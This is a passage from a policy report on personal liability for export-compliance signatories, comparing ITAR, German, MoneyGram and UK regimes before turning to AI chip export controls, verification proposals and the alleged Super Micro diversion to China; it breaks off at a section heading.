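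The alternative is that enforcement rarely reaches signatories, even when they have done something wrong. Island Pyrochemical and Darling support this view, because in both cases State found fault with applications or the person who submitted them, but penalised a company. Even companies usually escape a public penalty. State reached only 16 consent agreements in the years when it received those 8,547 disclosures, or about one for every 530. That ratio somewhat exaggerates the leniency, since one agreement can cover many disclosures and some agreements can come years after the disclosures.

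State has practical reasons to prefer a corporate respondent. A company can pay tens of millions of dollars, hire a special compliance officer and retrain its staff, which an individual cannot do. DDTC also relies on companies to report violations, and their employees might be less forthcoming with internal investigators if State regularly charged people who admitted mistakes. The cases against Lavery, Volfson and Baier fit this pattern because Lavery and Volfson were hardly separable from their firms, and Baier's employer was an Emirati company working for its own government.

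The record therefore suggests that State's own penalties rarely reach signatories. The threat may still affect them. Someone whose career depends on ITAR work may worry about debarment even if she has never heard of an official who was debarred, and her lawyer probably won't reassure her. Corporate fines may also frighten her, because a company that has just paid $36 million will want to know who signed. CSIS notes that penalties for export violations are rising while the government does less training and outreach. Companies therefore have more reason to rely on the employees who know the rules.

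To show that personal liability makes officials more careful, researchers would need to know how often officials refuse to sign and whether refusals rise after a well-known prosecution. Companies do not normally publish refusals, and the ITAR do not require officials to report them to State. When State settles a case over a false application, it could at least say whether the signatory knew the application was false and whether she still has the authority to sign.

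## Evidence from other offices with personal liability

The ITAR record isn't enough to tell whether personal liability makes empowered officials more careful, but other governments and industries also hold named people responsible for a company's compliance. Germany does this for exports, though the person it holds responsible is much more senior than an empowered official. American and British financial regulators do it too, and the British regulators have at least asked banks what changed.

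### Germany's export officer

A German company that applies to export weapons or listed dual-use goods generally has to name an *Ausfuhrverantwortlicher* (person responsible for exports). This requirement comes from the *Grundsätze der Bundesregierung zur Prüfung der Zuverlässigkeit von Exporteuren von Kriegswaffen* (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Technologie, 2001), the German government's principles for judging whether an exporter is reliable. The officer must be a member of the management board, a managing director or a partner who can legally represent the firm. The officer organises export compliance and chooses, trains and supervises the staff who handle it.

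*Firmeninterne Exportkontrolle* (2018), a leaflet for exporters from the German licensing agency BAFA, states that the officer is personally responsible for compliance. An employee with a registered general power to sign for the company is not senior enough for the role. The board must appoint the member who runs the deliveries that need licences, not whichever member has the most free time. *Revision of the Principles on the Reliability of Exporters*, a note by the law firm Oppenhoff, reports that BAFA specified the requirements for the post further in October 2020.

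The officer normally signs applications for war weapons in person. For other goods, a member of staff can sign, but the officer must declare in writing that he takes responsibility for applications he did not submit himself. This declaration used to be valid for one year. BAFA's *Änderung der Bekanntmachung zu den Grundsätzen der Bundesregierung zur Prüfung der Zuverlässigkeit* (2023) extended it to two years as part of an effort to speed up licensing.

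German criminal law makes wilfulness easier to prove than the American cases do. A person generally acts wilfully if they thought a violation possible and accepted the risk, which could well describe an official who notices 40 unexplained night-vision tubes and signs anyway. Wilfully exporting without a required licence can bring up to five years in prison. Wilfully breaking an arms embargo carries one to ten years, and breaking one through gross negligence can bring up to three. Managers can also be fined for negligently failing to prevent violations, for example by never setting up a working compliance programme. These offences apply to others in the company as well as the export officer.

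A company can also lose its licences because of doubts about the officer. If evidence suggests that he may have seriously broken the export rules, the authorities normally stop deciding the company's applications until they have established the facts, even if prosecutors have not opened an investigation. If the suspicion proves justified, they must refuse an application to export war weapons and should normally refuse one for other goods. Replacing the officer solves the problem only if the successor is reliable and the old officer has nothing more to do with licensed exports. Moving the job to a colleague on the board is usually not enough, because the whole board is responsible for company policy. This makes it harder for a company to blame everything on one person and carry on as before.

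If the New Hampshire night-vision company were German and its managing director were the export officer, he could order the warehouse to hold all 400 tubes, hire another compliance specialist, or tell the sales manager to stop arguing with her. But he would probably never compare the Danish army's contract for 360 tubes with the order for 400. The American empowered official might well do that, but she can't order the warehouse to hold the tubes.

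The managing director may want the sale more than an empowered official does, since the German rule gives the export-control post to the manager responsible for deliveries. But managers overrode the objections at ITT Night Vision, and Germany at least makes management liable.

A company could have both a specialist who signs and a board member who is accountable for her work. The 2001 principles allow this for most goods, but they give the specialist no protected right to refuse. It is also unclear whether the German system prevents more illegal exports than the American one. A board member who fears prison might build a better compliance programme, or he might sign a declaration every two years and leave the rest to his staff.

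### MoneyGram's compliance chief

Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, an American money-transfer company, from 2003 to May 2008. The Bank Secrecy Act required MoneyGram to have an effective programme against money laundering and to report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Haider was responsible for both.

Some of MoneyGram's outlets were helping criminals defraud its customers. In 2006 and 2007 the company's Fraud Department proposed a policy for disciplining or closing outlets with a high risk of fraud, and Haider had a draft by March 2007. The Sales Department objected, and MoneyGram did not adopt the policy while he worked there.

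In April 2007 the Fraud Department recommended closing specific outlets in Canada. Its director gave Haider and other senior managers spreadsheets on 49 of them, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*). Over six months, those outlets had accounted for about 58 per cent of the reported fraud on transfers to Canada. One man ran four of them, which together had 150 fraud reports and more than $300,000 in customer losses. Haider had final authority over closing outlets because of fraud concerns, but after Sales objected he left the vast majority of the 49 open.

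Haider had also set up the compliance programme so that the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally did not receive the Fraud Department's counts of complaints against each outlet. MoneyGram failed to file reports on many outlets with a disproportionate number of complaints.

MoneyGram settled with prosecutors first, in November 2012, and agreed to forfeit $100 million. In December 2014 FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider, and the government sued to collect it and to bar him from the financial industry. The alleged failures in the anti-laundering programme carried a penalty of $25,000 a day, so FinCEN could have asked for $4.75 million for the 190 days it counted. Because of the time limit on penalties, the count started only in November 2007, months after he received the spreadsheets.

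In *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Thomas E. Haider* (2016), Haider asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota to dismiss the suit, arguing that the act requires "each financial institution" to have an anti-laundering programme and that he was not a financial institution. Judge David Doty rejected the argument. The act's civil-penalty section covers partners, directors, officers and employees who wilfully violate the act, and the exceptions in that section did not include the programme requirement. An individual could therefore be penalised over a duty that the act places on the company.

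This appears to have been the first court decision in a civil action by FinCEN, according to WilmerHale's *AML Litigation and Individual Liability* (2016). But Doty decided only whether the case could proceed, not whether Haider had done what the government alleged, and no trial followed.

Haider settled in May 2017. He admitted the failures involving the outlets, the missing policy and the withheld information, paid $250,000, and accepted a three-year ban from compliance work at any money transmitter. Crowell & Moring's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017) describes the penalty as apparently the largest FinCEN had imposed on an individual. The settlement also ended his counterclaim that the government had leaked details of its investigation to the press.

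The government pursued Haider mostly for failing to use his powers, not for signing something false. An export official with the power to hold shipments would run the same risk. The Sales Department had opposed the closures and other senior managers had seen the spreadsheets, but Haider was the only defendant in the suit.

FinCEN's acting director said that holding Haider personally accountable would strengthen the compliance profession. It may have, but a single case that ended ten years after the spreadsheets is poor evidence of deterrence. After reading about it, one compliance chief might overrule Sales next time, while another might ask the company to give someone else the power to close outlets.

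### What British banks say has changed

Britain introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in March 2016 and fully extended it to insurers in December 2018. A parliamentary commission had complained that senior bankers escaped blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Under the regime, regulators must approve the most senior managers before they start work. Each has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business. Firms certify every year that a larger group of risk-taking staff are fit for their jobs, and they must obtain references covering the previous six years when they hire.

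The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, sent a voluntary survey to 140 firms in early 2020 and got 120 replies. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that 94 per cent of the senior managers who replied said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, and 83 per cent said it had improved their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues.

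The choice of respondents weakens the survey's evidence. One part of the survey went to the senior manager in charge of introducing the regime at each firm, and the other to the team that had helped. These people had a reason to think their work had been worthwhile. They were also answering their regulator, and the PRA itself advised some caution for that reason. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 regulated institutions. This objection seems weaker, since most of the firms surveyed replied and a larger sample of the same sort of people would have had the same bias.

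The PRA also cites a more independent survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body. That survey still measures opinion, as does a study by the trade association UK Finance, described in Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. The PRA's figures on staff discipline and a freedom of information response from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices conduct, record what firms and regulators did. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports the FCA's response.

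| Evidence | Coverage | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA survey of firms | 120 firms, early 2020 | 94% of senior managers and 96% of governance teams saw better behaviour | Opinion |
| PRA survey of its own supervisors | 2019 | About 70% said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account | Opinion |
| Banking Standards Board survey | Employees of member firms, 2016 and 2019 | Share who believed their leaders took responsibility rose from 58% to 66% | Opinion |
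| UK Finance study | 60 senior managers at 25 banks | More caution about risk | Opinion |
| Disciplinary notices to the PRA | About four and a half years to October 2020 | 16 about senior managers, 104 about certified staff | Record of discipline |
| FCA enforcement | March 2016 to September 2020 | 34 investigations, 11 closed without action, one fine | Record of enforcement |

Firms have to notify the PRA when they formally warn, suspend or dismiss someone, or cut their pay, for breaking the conduct rules. Firms sent 16 notices about senior managers, or about one for every 490 senior posts. Senior managers may have behaved well, or firms may have preferred not to discipline them or not to report it. The PRA thought the number looked modest and suggested reminding firms of their duty to notify.

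Bovill, the consultancy behind the request, compared the FCA's single fine with the almost 50,000 firms under the regime. The comparison makes enforcement look weak partly because about 48,000 of those firms had joined only in December 2019, less than a year before the count ended, and investigations take time.

None of these figures measures misconduct itself, since discipline and fines also depend on how much wrongdoing comes to light and how willing anyone is to act on it. Researchers could use the regime's staggered start to compare customer complaints or fraud losses at banks, which joined in 2016, with those at the investment firms and brokers that joined in 2019. The two groups do different business, so the comparison would be rough, but it would be more informative than another survey.

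Interviews give a more mixed picture than the PRA's percentages. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (Hickman and Brener, 2025) reports on interviews with people who had implemented the regime or worked under it. The interviewees all seemed to agree that documentation and accountability had improved, but disagreed about culture and professionalism. There was also a perception that firms had worked very hard on the regime in 2016 and that regulators had since turned to other things. Hickman's earlier paper, *Reforming Bank Culture* (2023), concluded that the regime was suitable in principle but was falling short in practice.

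There is decent evidence that naming responsible individuals changes how firms allocate and record decisions, but very little on whether it reduces wrongdoing. Better records would still be of some use to an exporter, especially records of who released a held shipment and why.

### Do good candidates stay away?

Before the British regime started, bankers worried that it would mean "heads on sticks" and make senior staff harder to recruit, as Jones reported for Reuters. Recruitment mostly doesn't seem to have become harder. In the PRA's survey, 83 per cent of firms said the regime had not made any senior role hard to fill. Some of the others had trouble finding heads of operations or chief risk officers, and a few thought that fewer people now wanted to be non-executive directors. Hickman and Brener (2024), in *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, heard that some candidates had been put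 off, particularly from non-executive posts, but the general view was that the regime had little effect on recruitment. Their interviewees did not support reports that candidates were demanding "danger money".

This is reassuring, but a firm that fills a post doesn't know who decided not to apply. The PRA found no data that could settle whether the regime had discouraged candidates from outside British finance. The result also may not carry over to exporters, because a senior job at a bank brings money and status that can make up for some personal risk, while an export compliance manager at a small manufacturer may get neither.

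Defensive behaviour looks like the more serious problem. Half the firms in the PRA's survey said the regime had made the industry more risk-averse. Some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees described managers who called in lawyers or avoided risks to protect themselves. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* (2022) warns that if firms see enforcement as rigid, they may come to treat good culture as box-ticking.

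However, banks had taken too many risks before 2008, and the regime was partly intended to make them more cautious. Showing that it went too far would require counting the sensible loans and products that managers turned down out of fear, which the surveys did not cover.

The same difficulty would arise with exports. An official who approves an illegal sale may be fined or debarred, whereas one who refuses a lawful sale faces no penalty from the government. That alone would push her towards refusing, but the company that pays her salary wants the sale, and it is hard to say which pressure is usually stronger. Regulators might be able to remove some of the unnecessary caution with fairly little effort by stating clearly what an official should check and keep on file. Firms told the PRA that part of their risk aversion came from not knowing what documentation the regulators expected.

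### Liability that follows authority

A common-sense reply to both worries is that people should answer only for what they could control. British senior managers have to take reasonable steps within their own area, but they are not automatically guilty when something goes wrong there. When the PRA fined Mr Hunter, a former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, it considered his job title, his experience, what he knew about the transactions and how closely he had been involved in negotiating them, according to A&O Shearman's *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps*. On the same principle, an empowered official should answer for an application she signed carelessly, but not for tubes that the warehouse shipped over her objection.

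This principle has a weakness, which is that it rewards people for having less authority. Haider would have been safer if someone else had been able to close the outlets. The British regime deals with this by listing responsibilities that a firm must assign to one or more senior managers, and Germany by requiring the export officer to be the manager who runs the deliveries. The ITAR have no equivalent rule for the authority to stop shipments.

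Formal authority may also give an official less control than it appears to. Haider admitted that he had the final say on closing outlets, yet he gave way to Sales. If a compliance chief orders a closure and Sales gets it reversed, whoever reversed it held the real authority and should bear the liability.

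## Who answers for AI chip exports today

Responsibility for AI chip exports falls mainly on the exporting company, which answers to the Commerce Department and does not have to give any employee a post like the empowered official's. A server can pass through four or five companies on its way to a data centre, and each mostly answers only for its own sale and what it knew at the time.

### Which chips need a licence

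The EAR list AI chips under classification 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. BIS sorts chips largely by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. In 2023 BIS set the main TPP threshold at 4,800.

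Whether a sale of these chips needs a licence depends on the destination and who owns the buyer. BIS changed the list of destinations on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for three groups of countries, which include China and other states under an American arms embargo. They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert the chips. Companies with an American headquarters or parent can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the transaction.

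If the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, the exporter needs a licence wherever the chips are going. A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by having its Norwegian subsidiary place the order. This requirement dates from November 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated it in May because exporters could have thought it had lapsed with the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued that rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, in January 2025, but the government never enforced it.

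### Who applies

The applicant is normally the exporter, meaning the American company that decides to send the goods abroad. It applies through BIS's online system, and an outside agent with a power of attorney can file on its behalf. In broad terms, the applicant certifies that the application is true to the best of its knowledge, that it will keep records and report material changes, and that it will be responsible for how the licence is used.

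The EAR have no equivalent of the empowered official. The person who submits the application need not be a manager, understand the penalties or have any right to investigate the deal, and no rule protects someone who refuses to submit it. A large chip company can choose to give a senior compliance manager these powers, but a small exporter can leave the application to a sales assistant. If the application turns out to be false, investigators may first have to work out which employee was responsible for its contents.

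### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia and most other AI chip companies design their chips and pay a foundry, usually in Taiwan, to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave foundries and chip packagers procedures for checking the designers they work for. A foundry must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless it can show otherwise, for example because the bureau has approved the designer. The November 2026 rule left some designers with fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

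*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes by which finished chips then reach customers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, and some through distributors. The few major distributors, including TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, rarely sell to the final customer. They supply many smaller resellers around the world.

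Suppose a server builder in California sells 100 servers, each containing eight H100s, to an American distributor. The distributor sells them to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, which has found a Malaysian data centre that wants them. The distributor sends the servers abroad, so it is the exporter and has to apply for the licence. Before November 2026 it probably would not have needed one for an ordinary Malaysian buyer, so even an employee with all of an empowered official's powers might have had no licence application to sign.

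Nvidia and the server builder have only sold goods inside the United States, and they don't apply for anything. If the reseller secretly sends the servers to Shenzhen, neither company is liable unless it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. The distributor is in much the same position, though it also has to answer for what it told BIS and for any licence conditions that apply to it. Under the ITAR, a licence holder might also have to answer for what the reseller did.

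The reseller is liable, since American export law applies to the goods wherever they go. BIS can impose a civil penalty on it without anyone else's agreement. But American officials would usually need the Malaysian government's help to see the reseller's books or visit its warehouse, and the Justice Department could put its owner on trial only after an arrest and probably an extradition. The company that broke the law is therefore the hardest to investigate. The big American companies would be much easier to investigate, but they have probably done nothing illegal.

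*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that chip controls depend on somebody being able to check who uses the chips and for what after the sale, and to detect diversion through third countries, but that the controls provide no means of doing either.

### What a seller has to know

The EAR define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, which BIS can infer from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. This is easier to prove than wilful blindness, because a distributor that has good reason to suspect a reseller and ships anyway may have knowledge even if it took no deliberate step to avoid the truth.

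Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a red flag is anything abnormal about a transaction that suggests an improper user or use, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business or a configuration that wouldn't suit the declared location. If the Malaysian data centre's address turned out to be a small office, the distributor would have a duty to inquire. It could go ahead if it got a convincing answer, but otherwise it should hold the servers or take the matter to BIS.

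The guidance also warns companies not to "self-blind", or cut themselves off from information they would otherwise receive, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from talking about how they will use the chips. Haider kept analysts at MoneyGram away from fraud counts, and a chip exporter that did the same with customer complaints would look a lot like it was self-blinding.

As with the ITAR's eligibility letter, an employee's knowledge can count as the company's. If a salesman hears over dinner that the servers are bound for Shenzhen, his employer may therefore be liable. An arms company's empowered official has the authority to question him, but a chip distributor doesn't have to give anyone that authority, so it has to rely on the salesman to report what he heard.

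The standard is limited because an exporter has traditionally had no general duty to check what the customer tells it unless there is a red flag, and a competent smuggler will make sure the order looks normal. The facts are also split between companies, so the reseller might have told the server builder's support staff one thing and the distributor another, and neither would see the contradiction.

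The November rule goes further for some sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres to do "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must check for direct or indirect ownership by anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. An exporter that never asked who owned the buyer would struggle to argue that it had complied.

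### When the customer only rents the chips

A company in Beijing could use the 800 chips in Malaysia by renting them. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Cloud access was still not directly regulated in July 2026, though BIS could restrict it through the conditions of a chip licence.

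Under the November rule, however, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The Malaysian data centre would exceed it by renting all 800 of its chips to the Beijing company.

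The operator also becomes answerable. If it bought the chips for Malaysian customers and took on the Beijing company a year later, the change of use would need a licence, even though the distributor's sale had been lawful. Operators already serving such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

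This puts a duty on operators, at the end of the chain, where there had been the least responsibility. It still depends on operators finding out who their customers are. The limit also applies only to a single data centre or a linked group, so a Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators without any of them needing a licence. Morrison Foerster also expects disputes over earlier deployments, because BIS makes what the firm calls contestable assertions about their legality.

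### Duties that already resemble certification

Some participants in the chip trade must already make regular statements to BIS. The most demanding programme is Data Center Validated End User, which began in October 2024. BIS vets a data centre in advance, and American exporters can then ship approved items to it under a general authorisation instead of applying for a licence each time, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*.

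In return, the operator must keep inventory logs and send BIS a report every six months. The logs show how many chips are still at a site. BIS can add up the chips exporters have shipped there, but the ordinary record-keeping rules don't require anyone to record how many remain.

Avellar and Grunewald describe these duties as current in September 2026. The November rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and amended the part of the EAR that contains the programme. The programme probably still exists in some form because it predates the AI Diffusion Rule, but an operator should check the amended text before relying on the programme.

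Foundries must also send BIS quarterly reports with customer information about certain chip designers. These reports cover the start of the supply chain, so they don't help determine what a reseller did with a finished server.

The conditions for selling chips to China come closer to what an empowered official signs. In January 2026 the government stopped presuming that it would refuse these sales and began to judge some of them case by case, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains. The conditions in the Federal Register include these:

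- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed 50 per cent of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- Making the chips for China must not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers rigorously, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

An exporter can support the first condition from its sales records. The second depends partly on a forecast about other companies' factories. The third requires the exporter to vouch for how a company in China will behave after delivery, and the ITAR's non-transfer certificate has the same weakness. None of the three requires a named employee to take personal responsibility for the answer.

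### Attestations, auditors and location checks

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS require more of these statements and have someone check them. They looked for methods the government could introduce within about a year and rated how reliably each would detect violations by three kinds of adversary: well-funded buyers with links to a state, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers who exist to supply banned customers. They based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test the methods.

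| Method | Effectiveness, as judged by Avellar and Grunewald | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through export documents | Low | People can forge documents |
| On-site inspection | High | Expensive, and the owner can stage equipment |
| Video inspection, by fixed cameras or a guided walk | Medium | AI can produce a fake video feed |
| Random requests to send back a particular chip | High | BIS would need a chip registry and trained staff abroad |
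| Measuring a chip's response time to find its location | High | It reveals nothing until the chip is installed |
| Stricter customer checks | Medium | Ownership data may be incomplete |
| Audits of customer checks | Medium | Exporters may not report every customer they should |
| Comparing the declared use with the customer's business | Low | A front company can have a plausible business |
| Audits of computing power supplied by cloud providers | Medium | Customers can split their work among providers |

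The stricter customer checks would produce something like an empowered official's certification. For high-risk sales, the exporter would collect the buyer's ownership structure, its directors' names, and the chips' address and intended use. It would screen the buyer against the government's lists and complete a standard attestation form for BIS, confirming that it had verified the buyer's ultimate owners and had either found no red flags or resolved and documented them.

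A false attestation would be easier to prosecute than silence, because the company would have committed itself to specific facts. But the company would be the one attesting, and the proposal doesn't require exporters to name the person who vouches for a customer, or give that person any power to refuse, though it would have data centres give inspectors the names of the staff who show them around.

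BIS could not check all these forms itself. The administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still leave it short of resources. They therefore propose letting private auditors do much of the checking, under an accreditation system that does not yet exist. Aarne and Grunewald had set out that idea in March 2026 in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. An accredited auditor could review an exporter's customer checks, look for self-blinding and report to BIS in a standard format. BIS could then use software to compare the reports with licence and shipping records and find customers the exporter had left out.

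An outside auditor depends less on any particular sale than an employee does. But if the exporter chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor still faces some pressure to be lenient, because strict auditors may lose clients to lenient ones. BIS could counter this by repeating a sample of the audits and withdrawing accreditation from auditors that miss too much.

Location checks depend less on trusting what people report. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less means the chip is within about 500 kilometres. If a server in Kuala Lumpur got such a reply, the chip could not be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away.

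A cheat can easily make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply. Making it seem nearer is harder, but someone who controlled the trusted server could do it. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for a company of Nvidia's size. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a version.

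The "high" ratings deserve some caution. A location check cannot detect a chip in a warehouse or on a ship, and it doesn't show whether a Malaysian or a Chinese company is renting a chip. On-site inspections are also rated "high", although prosecutors allege that men linked to Super Micro used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald discuss that case and advise inspectors to check that the equipment works, so their rating presumably assumes a careful inspector. They also accept that most of their methods rely to some extent on trusting the exporter or the chips' owner.

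### Two bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would make some of these checks compulsory. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip had been illegally diverted.

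The Commerce Department could choose among several kinds of mechanism, including location signals, inspections and company attestations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The choice matters because a company attestation without supporting evidence would add little to what exporters already tell BIS. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections and doesn't require surprise ones. She is right that an owner with enough notice could move the evidence, but Commerce could presumably make the visits unpredictable.

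The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked about his account. Foster's account is easy to believe because Nvidia has itself worked on location checks.

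Supporters hope to pass the bill as part of the annual defence authorisation act. By mid-October, the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate's version, and negotiators expected to release the final text in December.

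The Remote Access Security Act deals with rented chips. It would let BIS regulate remote access to advanced computing power when that access threatens national security or foreign policy. It was still before Congress in the summer of 2026, with versions in both chambers. (A separate bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, would only let cloud providers report suspicious customers voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).)

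BIS has since used its existing powers to do part of what the Remote Access Security Act would allow. The bill could still be useful, because the November rule regulates cloud customers indirectly, by controlling the chips in the data centre. A data-centre operator might argue in court that taking on a new tenant is not an export or a transfer. That argument would be much weaker if Congress had given BIS explicit authority over remote access.

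## The Super Micro case and overridden shipment holds

Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips, had a compliance team that could hold shipments. Neither the ITAR nor the EAR requires a company to give anyone that power. Federal prosecutors allege that one of the company's founders and a manager in its Taiwan office bypassed the holds and sent servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars to China.

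### The alleged route to China

On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, then 71, co-founded Super Micro and was a director and its senior vice-president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, though the company called him a sales manager. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

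Everything in the indictment is an allegation. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China, which nobody involved had a licence to do.

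Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure covers all of its purchases, though news reports often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. The Justice Department gives a value for the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China.

The indictment suggests that the defendants were hurrying to ship before new chip restrictions that were due to start on 13 May 2025. The government had announced these in January, presumably as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Sending the servers to China was already illegal, but the new rule could have required a licence for the sale to Company-1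 itself. Someone would then have had to apply to BIS and answer questions about the customer.

### Holds, audits and dummy servers

Company-1's purchases grew suspiciously fast. It accounted for $99.7 million of Super Micro's revenue in fiscal 2024, making it the eleventh-largest customer, and most of the $2.5 billion must have come later. According to Nonpro Archive's summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, the compliance team placed holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders increased. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds and undermine the audits.

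The first audit took place in late 2024. Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, who worked for Super Micro, to carry it out. He also worked with Company-1's executives to manage what auditors could see, and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for all the servers it was buying.

A board member led a separate investigation that year, after Super Micro's outside accounting firm, EY, had resigned in the middle of an audit. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the investigation, which included 11 export transactions, found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls. If the indictment is right, the investigation missed a scheme that was already running.

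In March 2025 the Company-1 executive sent Liaw a news story about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. The $510 million in shipments followed within weeks.

Super Micro planned a stricter audit for August 2025. By then the real servers were gone, so Sun and Chang allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with dummies, non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes. Sun said the job would need about 100 people, plus forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus to the hotel. During the audit, the employee from Super Micro's compliance team was off site, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. Sun reported to Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

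In December, BIS sent one of its own officers to check on the servers. Before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker peeling serial-number stickers off boxes with a hair dryer and putting them on others. Sun allegedly met the officer under the name "Michael" and said he worked for Company-1's law firm.

### What Sun has admitted and Liaw denies

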